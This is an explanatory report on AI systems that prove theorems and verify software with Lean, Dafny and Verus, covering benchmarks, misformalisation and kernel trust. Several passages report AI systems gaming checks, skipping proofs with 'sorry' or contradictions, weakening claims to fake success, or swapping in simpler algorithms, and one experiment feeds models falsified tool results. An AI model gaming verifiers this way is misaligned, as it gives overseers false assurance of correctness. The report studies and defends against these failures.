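Other successful provers combine informal reasoning with Lean in different ways. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system built by the company Harmonic, which uses a specially trained model to choose a proof's next tactic or short series of tactics, whereas Gemini writes whole proofs in LEAP. A tactic may leave several goals, and one unprovable goal is enough to rule it out, so Aristotle picks a promising tactic and tries the hardest goal it leaves first. It also tries to disprove each goal so it can abandon false ones early.

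Aristotle runs a loop much like LEAP's around this search. It writes an informal proof, divides it into lemmas, tries to prove them, and revises the list if the theorem is still unproved. On difficult problems it can also retrain its model on its own search attempts. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with machine-checked proofs, using a separate program for geometry. On Lean-IMO-Bench it matched Numina's 76.7% on the Basic set but scored only 20.0% on the Advanced set.

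AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, accepts a problem in ordinary or formal language. An appendix by Ono and Zhang to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026) explains that the system returns the formal statement and the proof in separate files, so a mathematician can inspect the statement, which is usually short, and let Lean check the proof. Axiom and Numina each reported solving all 12 Putnam 2025 problems. Aristotle solved ten, according to Liu and colleagues, and nine in two rollouts run by Kung and colleagues.

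Numina's result depended on an ordinary-language review loop as well as on Lean. It solved four of the 12 problems without its informal prover and 11 with it. The informal prover is a version of Huang and Yang's scaffold that uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview and requires a proof to pass three checks instead of five. The judge's mistakes were relatively harmless here because Claude still had to turn the argument into a proof that Lean accepted. Some of the gain may have come from adding a second strong model and not from the review process.

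Liu and colleagues tested the review process separately on problem B4. Numina completed the formal proof after five rounds when the informal prover revised its solution in response to criticism, but had not succeeded after ten when the prover wrote independent solutions instead. As with LEAP's reviewer, this evidence comes from a single problem.

The last problem, A5, took a budget of about $1,000 instead of the standard $50. The agent kept getting stuck on one key lemma until Liu and colleagues gave that lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context, as LEAP does with every lemma.

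The published times for all 12 problems total 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for Axiom and 3,889 for Numina. These totals are weak evidence about which design is more efficient, because the systems used different models and Numina did everything one step at a time.

### Newer models in a plain loop

Much of this scaffolding may matter less with stronger base models. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on 100 formalised problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Its simple scaffold gives a model 40 turns to search mathlib, run Lean code and submit one proof, with no graph of lemmas or reviewer.

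As of 29 October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 26% in this loop and the newer Gemini 4 Argon 99%. Three Claude models had scored 100%, the cheapest at an average of $0.56 per problem. Among specialised systems running in their own scaffolds, AlephProver had scored 100% and Aristotle 86%.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had predicted that the advantage of their full agent might shrink as models improved, and these scores fit that prediction. But the best models score 100% on this benchmark, so it cannot show whether a more elaborate scaffold would help them on harder problems.

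Even in a simple loop, the result depends on when the model stops working and submits a proof. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submitted were correct, but it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything, so its solve rate was 16%. Vals AI had tried to prevent this by showing the model a turn counter, giving increasingly urgent warnings and, on the last turn, removing every tool except the one for submitting a proof.

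## Do numerical checks, test programs and program verifiers give similar gains?

The gains from numerical checks, test programs and program verifiers differ widely because these checks catch different shares of a model's errors. A Lean proof covers every step of an argument, but the model has to write all of it in Lean. Checks that take less work cover less. A calculator can confirm one line of a derivation, and a test suite can show that a program works on the cases it includes. A program verifier can prove that a program meets a written specification on every input, but only for the properties in the specification. The gains also depend on whether the check runs at all, since in some scaffolds it runs only if the model calls it.

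### Testing equations as the model writes them

Before a scaffold can use a calculator as a check, it has to find something in the model's text that a calculator can test. Equations are an easy target. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a scaffold that tests them while the model is still writing:

1. Pattern-matching code scans each new piece of text for finished equations. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
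2. The code skips equations that probably make no claim. In x = θ/A, the lone symbol on the left suggests a definition. In x² + 2x + 1 = 0, x appears on only one side, which suggests a condition to solve.
3. SymPy, a program for calculating with formulas, works out both sides. If they contain letters, it substitutes sample numbers and compares the results.
4. If the two sides differ, the scaffold stops the model and deletes whatever followed the faulty step. It then adds a sentence that gives the two values and tells the model to redo the step, and the model continues from there.

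The scaffold intervenes at most three times per question. If SymPy cannot evaluate an equation or takes too long, the model continues without interruption. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and does not require a second model.

Elimelech and colleagues ran three open models five times on each of 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with and without the checks.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted at least once |
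|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The models wrote only 6–7% more text with the checks on. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers where the checker found an error, and did not measurably change on the others.

The gain also depended on how hard each problem was for the model. Elimelech and colleagues grouped the problems by how many of four unchecked attempts had succeeded, then compared checked and unchecked accuracy on a fifth attempt. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose by more than 8 points in each of the groups with one, two or three successes, and together these groups accounted for about 82% of the total improvement. Problems the model had solved all four times left little room for improvement. On problems it had never solved, knowing that a line was wrong seldom helped, because the checker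 doesn't supply the correct line or a better method. The checks mostly helped the model avoid slips on problems it already knew how to solve.

The experiment compared checked answers only with uninterrupted ones, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from locating the error and how much from simply telling the model to redo a step.

SymPy checks each equation without the context of the problem, so it can reject valid steps and accept wrong ones. For example, a problem may state that n is a whole number, which makes cos(πn) = (−1)ⁿ true. If the checker tries n = 1/2, the left side is 0 and the right side is the imaginary number i, so it rejects the valid step. In the yogurt problem, a model that misreads 30 days as 31 would write 31 × 2.5 = 77.5, which passes because the arithmetic is correct. The checker found a fault in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model.

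The checker also flagged many correct answers. In Qwen3-30B's unchecked runs, the same rule would have flagged over half of all answers, although only 38% were wrong. Even if it caught 72% of the wrong answers, about half of the answers it flagged would have been correct. In some of these correct answers, the model had probably made a real slip and fixed it later, and in others the checker had probably rejected a valid equation. Accuracy still rose despite these false alarms, perhaps because a model that redoes a correct step can reach the same result again.

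### A check helps only if it runs

In that scaffold, software determines when checks run. Many others give the model a calculator or a verifier and make its use optional. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared compulsory and optional checking when a tool gives a wrong result.

They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems and tools for solving them. In half of the 496 trials, hidden software tried to replace one tool result with a plausible false one. Asked for the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3, for example, the tool returned 88/5 instead of 16. There were four arrangements:

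- no added check;
- compulsory reflection, in which the scaffold intercepted the first answer and told the model to review its reasoning and tool use before answering again;
- an optional reviewer, a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result;
- an optional tool that tested the result by a different calculation, such as substituting a root back into its equation.

| Arrangement | Haiku 4.5, right after a false result | Sonnet 5, right after a false result |
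|---|---|---|
| No added check | 21 of 29 (72%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| Compulsory reflection | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Optional reviewer | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Optional tool | 23 of 29 (79%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |

When the checks were optional, accuracy was about 80%, hardly better than with no added check. The models called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and the checking tool in 19 of 55, although they often recalculated the result themselves. Across both arrangements, they answered correctly in 76 of the 78 trials where they checked the false result in any way, and in 12 of the 31 where they did not.

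These figures do not show that reflection is a better check than a fresh reviewer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi caution that they did not isolate verifier quality, because one check ran every time and the others ran only when the model chose to use them. The models may also have checked mainly when the error was easy to spot, which would make checking look more effective than it is. Forcing the model to use each verifier every time would settle this, but the researchers left that experiment for later work.

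The perfect score probably also overstates the benefit of reflection. The problems were easy enough to redo without a tool, and the software falsified at most one result per trial. In 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory reflection, the model repeated the same call and got the true value, whereas a tool with a lasting fault would have given the false value again.

Compulsory review did harm in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where models abandoned right answers. Here it did not reduce accuracy on the trials where the tools returned correct results, though each model once distrusted such a result. The difference may be that the model could recompute the disputed value, whereas a model reviewing an answer from memory has no new information. Designers should therefore have the scaffold run a check itself when the check seldom rejects right answers, and be more careful about forcing one that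 often does.

### From some inputs to every input

Programs offer more to check than single equations do, because a scaffold can run them. A test suite tries a program on chosen inputs. A program verifier reads the code and tries to prove that it is right for all of them. Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in. This Dafny program doubles a whole number by repeatedly adding 2:

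```
method Double(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == 2 * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && s == 2 * i
  {
    s := s + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires the result s to equal 2n. The `invariant` is a fact that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Dafny proves that it holds at the start, when s and i are both 0, and that each pass through the loop preserves it. The loop stops when i equals n, so s must then equal 2n. The proof covers every whole number, while tests on the numbers from 0 to 1,000 would not check any larger number.

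A specification that required the output to contain exactly the positive numbers from the input could have caught the HumanEval solution that cut off decimals. The verifier would have had to cover every list, including those with decimals.

Dafny passes most of the logical work to an SMT solver, which searches for values that would make a formula true. If no values can violate the specification, the proof is complete. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers often have to supply invariants and other hints. Dafny would reject the doubling program without its invariant, even though the code is correct. A rejection can therefore mean that the code is wrong or only that the proof is incomplete.

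Verus does a similar job for programs written in Rust. In Lean, the author has to construct more of the proof, usually with tactics.

Tests remain useful for whatever the specification leaves out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a scaffold for security software. The scaffold first runs a program verifier, which returns a precise error when a proof fails, often with an input that makes the program violate the specification. It then compares the program's outputs with published answers and tests whether the program can communicate with other implementations and whether its running time could leak secrets.

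### What verifier feedback adds

Writing a correct program is much easier for a model than proving it correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older model o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the 189 Lean programming tasks in VERINA, but successful proofs for only 4.9%. It also reports that models verified 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks in Vericoding, a benchmark of 12,504 specifications.

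Those three percentages do not compare the languages fairly, because Vericoding uses different problems in each. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead provides matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. Each model wrote a program with its proof, received the verifier's errors and tried again. A language-model judge then checked whether the accepted programs used the requested algorithm. Each cell below gives the share that the verifier accepted, then the share that also passed the judge.

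| Model and limit | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21.0% / 13.5% | 7.7% / 7.0% | 12.6% / 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny between its first submission and the end of the 15 repair rounds. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early, and for the same amount of computation it did no better by repairing one program than by starting several afresh. With ten runs, GPT-OSS-120B solved more Lean tasks than either of the other two models did with one run.

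The Dafny loop nearly tripled the pass rate, a much bigger gain than the 1 to 6 points from checking equations, but the two figures measure different things. A first submission in Dafny fails if a single invariant is missing, so many failures can be fixed by improving the proof without changing the program. An ordinary mathematics answer needs no such proof. The Dafny loop also used up to 15 extra rounds, while the equation checks added a few per cent to the length of an answer. Tests can also bring large gains, as Brown and colleagues showed with repeated attempts at real software bugs.

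The language affected where the models got stuck. In Dafny they could usually write valid code and work on its logic. In Verus they often failed to write code the verifier could read, and in Lean they sometimes used tactics or lemmas that don't exist.

The judge rejected 12 of the 43 Dafny programs by Gemini that had passed the verifier. Some programs in the study skipped the proof by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows, or by using Lean's `sorry`. Others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A scaffold can search for forbidden commands, but the simpler algorithms pass because the specification doesn't say which method to use.

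Scores on ProofBench rose quickly, so newer models would probably do better on *AlgoVeri* too. Work on real software already goes well beyond textbook algorithms. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent wrote Verus proofs for two cryptographic libraries without changing the code that runs. Its scaffold rejected edits that weakened the claim or added trusted assumptions, because earlier runs had produced false successes. There were no repeated trials, so the results show that an agent can write such proofs but not how often it would succeed.

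### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic and the startup Theorem applied the method to much more software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the system automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. The libraries belonged to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs cover 239 of its entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. Fuzzing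 could never establish this by trying every input, since there are more than four billion possible inputs of four bytes alone.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, written for Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. Rocq checks them, so nobody has to read them. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

Trying to prove that programs could not crash also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs caused data to be written past the end of the memory set aside for it. Code that can crash in this way must be patched before the proof can succeed.

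A library with these proofs can still contain bugs. The guarantee doesn't cover functions that none of the 239 entry points reaches. It also doesn't cover wrong results that cause no crash, so a program could give the wrong answer every time and still satisfy a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

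The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes this model as a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out multithreading (several parts of a program running at once), dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faults in real hardware. A version of the program compiled for another kind of processor contains different instructions, so it needs its own proof. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

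A proof about compiled code does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs, while proofs about source code leave more of the surrounding software unchecked. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run.

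Anthropic and Theorem also checked for more than crashes in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that the interpreter matched a formal description of the language. The proof could not show that this description matched the Python people actually use, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both that Python and Claude's interpreter. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

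Google DeepMind has since proved stronger properties of parts of the code behind the widely used messaging app Signal, again at the level of machine instructions (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. Lean checks all of them, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that a user still has to trust.

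## When does a passed check fail to show that the answer is right?

However many lines of proof Lean accepts, they are only as useful as the statement they prove. Someone who hears that Lean has checked a proof still needs to know three things:

- Does the proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the formal statement say what its author meant?
- Is the result new, or of interest to anyone?

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement has the intended meaning. One that doesn't is called a misformalisation. It can turn a very hard problem into a trivial one, and Lean gives no error because the proof is valid.

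### Two trivial proofs

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one natural number from another must return a natural number. When the true answer would be negative, Lean returns 0, so 2 − 3 evaluates to 0.

This can ruin the statement of a conjecture that Hardy and Littlewood made in 1923. Let π(n) be the number of primes up to n. They conjectured that π(x) + π(y) − π(x + y) is never negative when x and y are at least 2. For x = 10 and y = 20, it is 4 + 8 − 10 = 2. The conjecture contradicts another of theirs that number theorists trust more, so it is probably false. Yet this file compiles:

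```
import Mathlib

theorem hardy_littlewood (x y : ℕ) (hx : 2 ≤ x) (hy : 2 ≤ y) :
    0 ≤ Nat.primeCounting x + Nat.primeCounting y
        - Nat.primeCounting (x + y) :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof, `Nat.zero_le`, is the fact that every natural number is at least 0, and it uses nothing about primes. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the true result is negative. If π(x) + π(y) − π(x + y) were really −5 for some x and y, Lean would compute 0 and the inequality would still hold. Writing the claim as π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y) avoids the subtraction and makes the problem hard again.

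Other operations have similar stand-in values, such as 0 for division by zero. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a critique of automatic translation into Lean, describes code that looks for a natural number with a certain property and silently uses 0 if there is none.

Contradictory hypotheses cause a different problem. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The next theorem has one condition too many:

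```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (he : Even n) (h1 : 2 < n) (h2 : n < 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

No number is both greater than 2 and less than 2, so the theorem applies to no number and counts as true in logic whatever its conclusion. The tactic `exfalso` lets Lean prove the theorem by finding a contradiction in the hypotheses, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finds it. The same two lines would also prove that n is *not* the sum of two primes. The mistake is easy to see in a file this short, but in a long one, one of the conflicting conditions might be in a definition hundreds of lines away.

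A mistranslation can also look sensible. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* points out that if a translator changes "odd" to "prime", the file may still compile. Mathematicians have wondered since ancient times whether any odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 is. If "odd" is changed to "prime", the answer is immediately no, because the only smaller divisor of a prime is 1.

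### Statements too long to read

An expert still has to compare the Lean statement with the theorem in the paper, which is usually easy when the statement is short. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper with Lean code could easily assume that it does.

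Some statements are too long to compare quickly. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that mathlib lacks. In Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

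That argument has some force, because a wrong definition would often make a theorem false and so impossible to prove. If the file defined one sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But a list with extra entries would still contain every finite simple group, so a proof of completeness alone would not reveal the extra entries.

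### AIProver

Models often produce Lean code that compiles but has the wrong meaning. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, cite ShadowBench, a test in which the best agent's Lean translations compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2%.

Jana and colleagues call a Lean translation semantically correct if it states exactly the original theorem, under the same definitions, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. They tested systems on 771 theorems that had no public Lean version to copy. Of these, 71 came from a textbook and 700 from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. Claude had translated the Mizar theorems and proofs into English, and each system had to translate the English into Lean.

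Two language-model judges then each compared the Lean statement with the Mizar original, and an English back-translation of the Lean with the English text the system had received. All four verdicts had to be positive. A theorem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts compiled, passed the judges and had a complete proof.

| System | Compiled | Also complete and semantically correct |
|---|---|---|
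| Claude Code | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% |
| Codex | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Codex with Numina | 100.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |

Here, Claude Code used Claude Opus 5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.6 Sol. On their own, both produced files that compiled for more than 90% of the theorems, but fewer than half of the theorems had a complete and faithful version among the four attempts.

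AIProver combines an open 119-billion-parameter model with a scaffold developed alongside it. Claude Code and Codex plan the work and AIProver writes the Lean, so the gain comes from a second model as well as from a better scaffold. Claude Code got most of the same improvement with Numina. On the 471 theorems about logic and the foundations of mathematics, Claude Code scored 70.7% with AIProver and 70.1% with Numina. Codex gained far more from AIProver than from Numina.

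AIProver shows that a scaffold can improve compilation much more than correctness. An automatic search for a better scaffold raised the share of theorems that compiled from 57.6% to 84.4%, but the share with a complete, correct version rose only from 15.7% to 22.6%. Training the model as well raised these shares to 94.8% and 36.7%. This training gave a reward of 0.50 for the right theorem with an unfinished proof and 0.30 for a complete proof of the wrong theorem.

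### Can the semantic judges be trusted?

The judges that produced these scores are language models, which can make the same mistakes as each other and accept wrong answers. Requiring four positive verdicts reduces that risk, but allowing four attempts adds some of it back. If the four-way check accepted 5% of wrong translations, independently across attempts, a system that got a theorem wrong four times would still receive credit about 19% of the time. If the check also never rejected a correct translation, Codex's true scores would be about 19% without AIProver and 54% with it.

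The gap between those two figures is wider than the published one because the weaker system has more wrong answers that the judges could accept by mistake. Random false acceptances therefore can't explain AIProver's lead, though they could inflate every score in the table. The lead would be less secure if AIProver's mistakes were harder to spot than the other systems' mistakes.

During reinforcement learning, Jana and colleagues did not have to rely on these judges, because they had a reference version of each theorem in Lean. They used automatic tactics to try to prove the reference from the candidate and the candidate from the reference. If only one proof succeeded, one statement may be stronger than the other, so the candidate earned half marks for meaning. The tactics must not be too powerful, because if they can prove both theorems from scratch, they can also prove each from the other,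 even when the two have different meanings. The test also needs a trusted Lean statement for comparison, which a mathematician with a new theorem doesn't have.

Neither method checks whether the Lean proof follows the original proof. Jana and colleagues did not score this because they found no reliable way to do so. They cite evidence that models often repair invalid steps silently while translating a proof into Lean. In that case the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

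### What the solved Erdős problems said

Lists of open problems are especially prone to misformalisation, because short questions often leave conditions unstated. Erdős problem 123 starts with three whole numbers, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. It asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct products of their powers, where no product in the sum divides another. With 2, 3 and 5, for example, 11 = 5 + 6. But the wording allows all three numbers to be 1, in which case the only product is 1 and the answer is trivially no. A literal translation into Lean would include this case and so fail to state the intended problem. In *Star Fleet Math*, Snyder presents an AI-generated proof of a version, labelled in the Lean code as the intended statement, that requires all three numbers to be greater than 1.

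AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, worked from statements that volunteers had written for a public collection. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, looked at what the nine proofs had settled. Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants, and the nine statements belong to seven problems:

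- Four problems were clearly resolved.
- Problem 741 now counts as solved, but only under some readings of the question.
- Two of the three parts of problem 12 were settled, and the problem remains open.
- Only a variant of problem 138 was settled, though Erdős had posed that variant himself, and the main problem remains open.

The answer to one part of problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set is the share of whole numbers that belong to it, but that share doesn't always approach a single value as more numbers are counted. For example, 11% of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1, but 56% of those up to 1,999 do, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values. This set therefore has a lower density of about 11% and an upper density of about 56%, but no exact density. The agent's answer was no for exact density and yes for upper density, and the question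 for lower density is still open. Lean could confirm both answers, but not which kind of density Erdős meant.

### Left to Solve

The website Left to Solve lists open problems and invites anyone to have an AI agent work on them. Its home page says, "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." On 1 December 2026, the Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* brought the project wider attention.

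An early version of the home page listed 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 had Lean statements, so the checker had nothing to check a proof against for the other 97%. Lean had accepted 368 proofs, all in the previous 24 hours. The page described them as "mostly of known results" and reported zero open problems solved.

The strongest criticism comes from Richard DeMillo, who is writing a book that attacks uncritical trust in machine-checked proofs. In Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), he gives the number in the headlines as 2,616. He writes that thousands of accepted submissions still need more review and that "many" have already been classified as answering the wrong mathematical question. He doesn't say how many, so we can't tell from his post how common the problem was.

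The site's own numbers are still a reason to doubt the headline. The count of 2,616 exceeds the number of open problems that originally had Lean statements, so either it includes known results or the project added many new formal statements within days. Statements written that quickly would need careful review before anyone could treat their proofs as solutions to the original problems.

### New to Lean or new to mathematics?

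A known theorem may have no Lean proof because nobody has written one. Left to Solve listed 1,986 such results alongside its open problems. Proving one in Lean adds to formal mathematics but does not answer an open question.

Even a proof of an open problem may contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that AI solved many Erdős problems by making simple changes to well-known techniques, often on questions that mathematicians had forgotten. They make an exception for three solved problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous and had been the subject of many papers. For their benchmark, Bloom picked 68 open problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none.

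No checker can determine whether a result is original, and experts find it hard too. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent". Once experts have confirmed that a Lean proof states the right theorem, they can at least spend their time on what the result contributes.

### Protecting the statement

The most direct defence against misformalisation is to have subject experts approve the statement before any system tries to prove it. In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the statements came from *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's open collection, which asks its contributors to report and correct misformalisations. An automatic system wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. In *MathAdv* (2026), another benchmark, a second model and a human expert compare each Lean statement with the English, and then another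 expert makes the final check.

Language-model judges can help find errors for people to review. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) hides the proof from the judge that assesses the theorem statement, so that a good proof can't lead the judge to accept a wrong statement.

Trying to prove the negation of a Lean statement can also expose some mistakes in it. For example, the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros could be disproved at once. FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, partly because some conjectures are false. But a disproof can also show that the Lean statement is wrong.

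The two trivial theorems above would pass that test, because both are true as written. Looking for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses would expose the problem with the Goldbach theorem, since none exists and the theorem is therefore vacuously true. The Hardy–Littlewood theorem passes both tests, since x = 10 and y = 20 satisfy its conditions. The best clue that something is wrong with it is that a conjecture about primes has a one-line proof that does not mention them. An unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to recheck the statement, although some open problems do have easy solutions.

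### Protecting the proof

A correct statement also needs a genuine proof, and AI systems sometimes satisfy a checker without doing the task. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use comparator and allow only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this limit, a system could add the conclusion as an axiom. The limit doesn't ensure that the theorem states the intended problem, so both trivial theorems above would pass, since their proofs use only permitted axioms.

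This still requires trusting the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this undermines the case for independent checkers. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

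De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The developer of nanoda had fixed its bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and the false proof had passed only an outdated version of nanoda. An independent kernel therefore gives some protection, but only to users who keep it up to date.

For stronger protection, Lean's developers have since added a command that rechecks a project with four more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory used in that proof is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof, supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so another of the four kernels is a Rust version of it.

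Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Such bugs were rare for many years, though AI found several in 2026. Results from ShadowBench and AIProver suggest that a much more common danger is a formal statement that mistranslates the original problem.

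Very large proofs are harder to recheck. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine that Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that the current method of using external kernels does not scale to projects of this size, and that Lean's developers are working on checking such projects in pieces.

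## Do default settings understate what a model can do?

Default settings often understate what a model can do, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as the default. There are at least three candidates:

- A chat product such as ChatGPT. The company decides which tools the model has and, unless the user changes the setting, how long it reasons.
- A query through the API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. The programmer sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.
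- The provider's own agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, which runs the model in a loop and lets it use a command line.

Even a chat product can contain a scaffold. According to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro is several models combined in a framework that outsiders can't inspect. Companies have other models check the main model's work and prompt it to try harder, so a "default" answer may already have been through a review loop.

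The choice of default made a large difference when Jana and colleagues tested translation into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a complete and faithful Lean version of 25.2% of the theorems when queried directly, 34.1% with Codex (the provider's own agent), and 62.4% with AIProver. AIProver's gain is therefore 37 points over a direct query but 28 points over Codex. With the older GPT-5.5, Codex did slightly worse than a direct query, 22.8% against 25.0%.

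### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof has twice compared a model on its own with scaffolds built on the same model on research mathematics. Each batch has ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, so the models could not have seen the solutions. The organisers run every system themselves, giving it one attempt at each problem, 24 hours in total and no human help.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from June. Two or three experts graded each proof without knowing which system had written it. The organisers then chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two count as passes.

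| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

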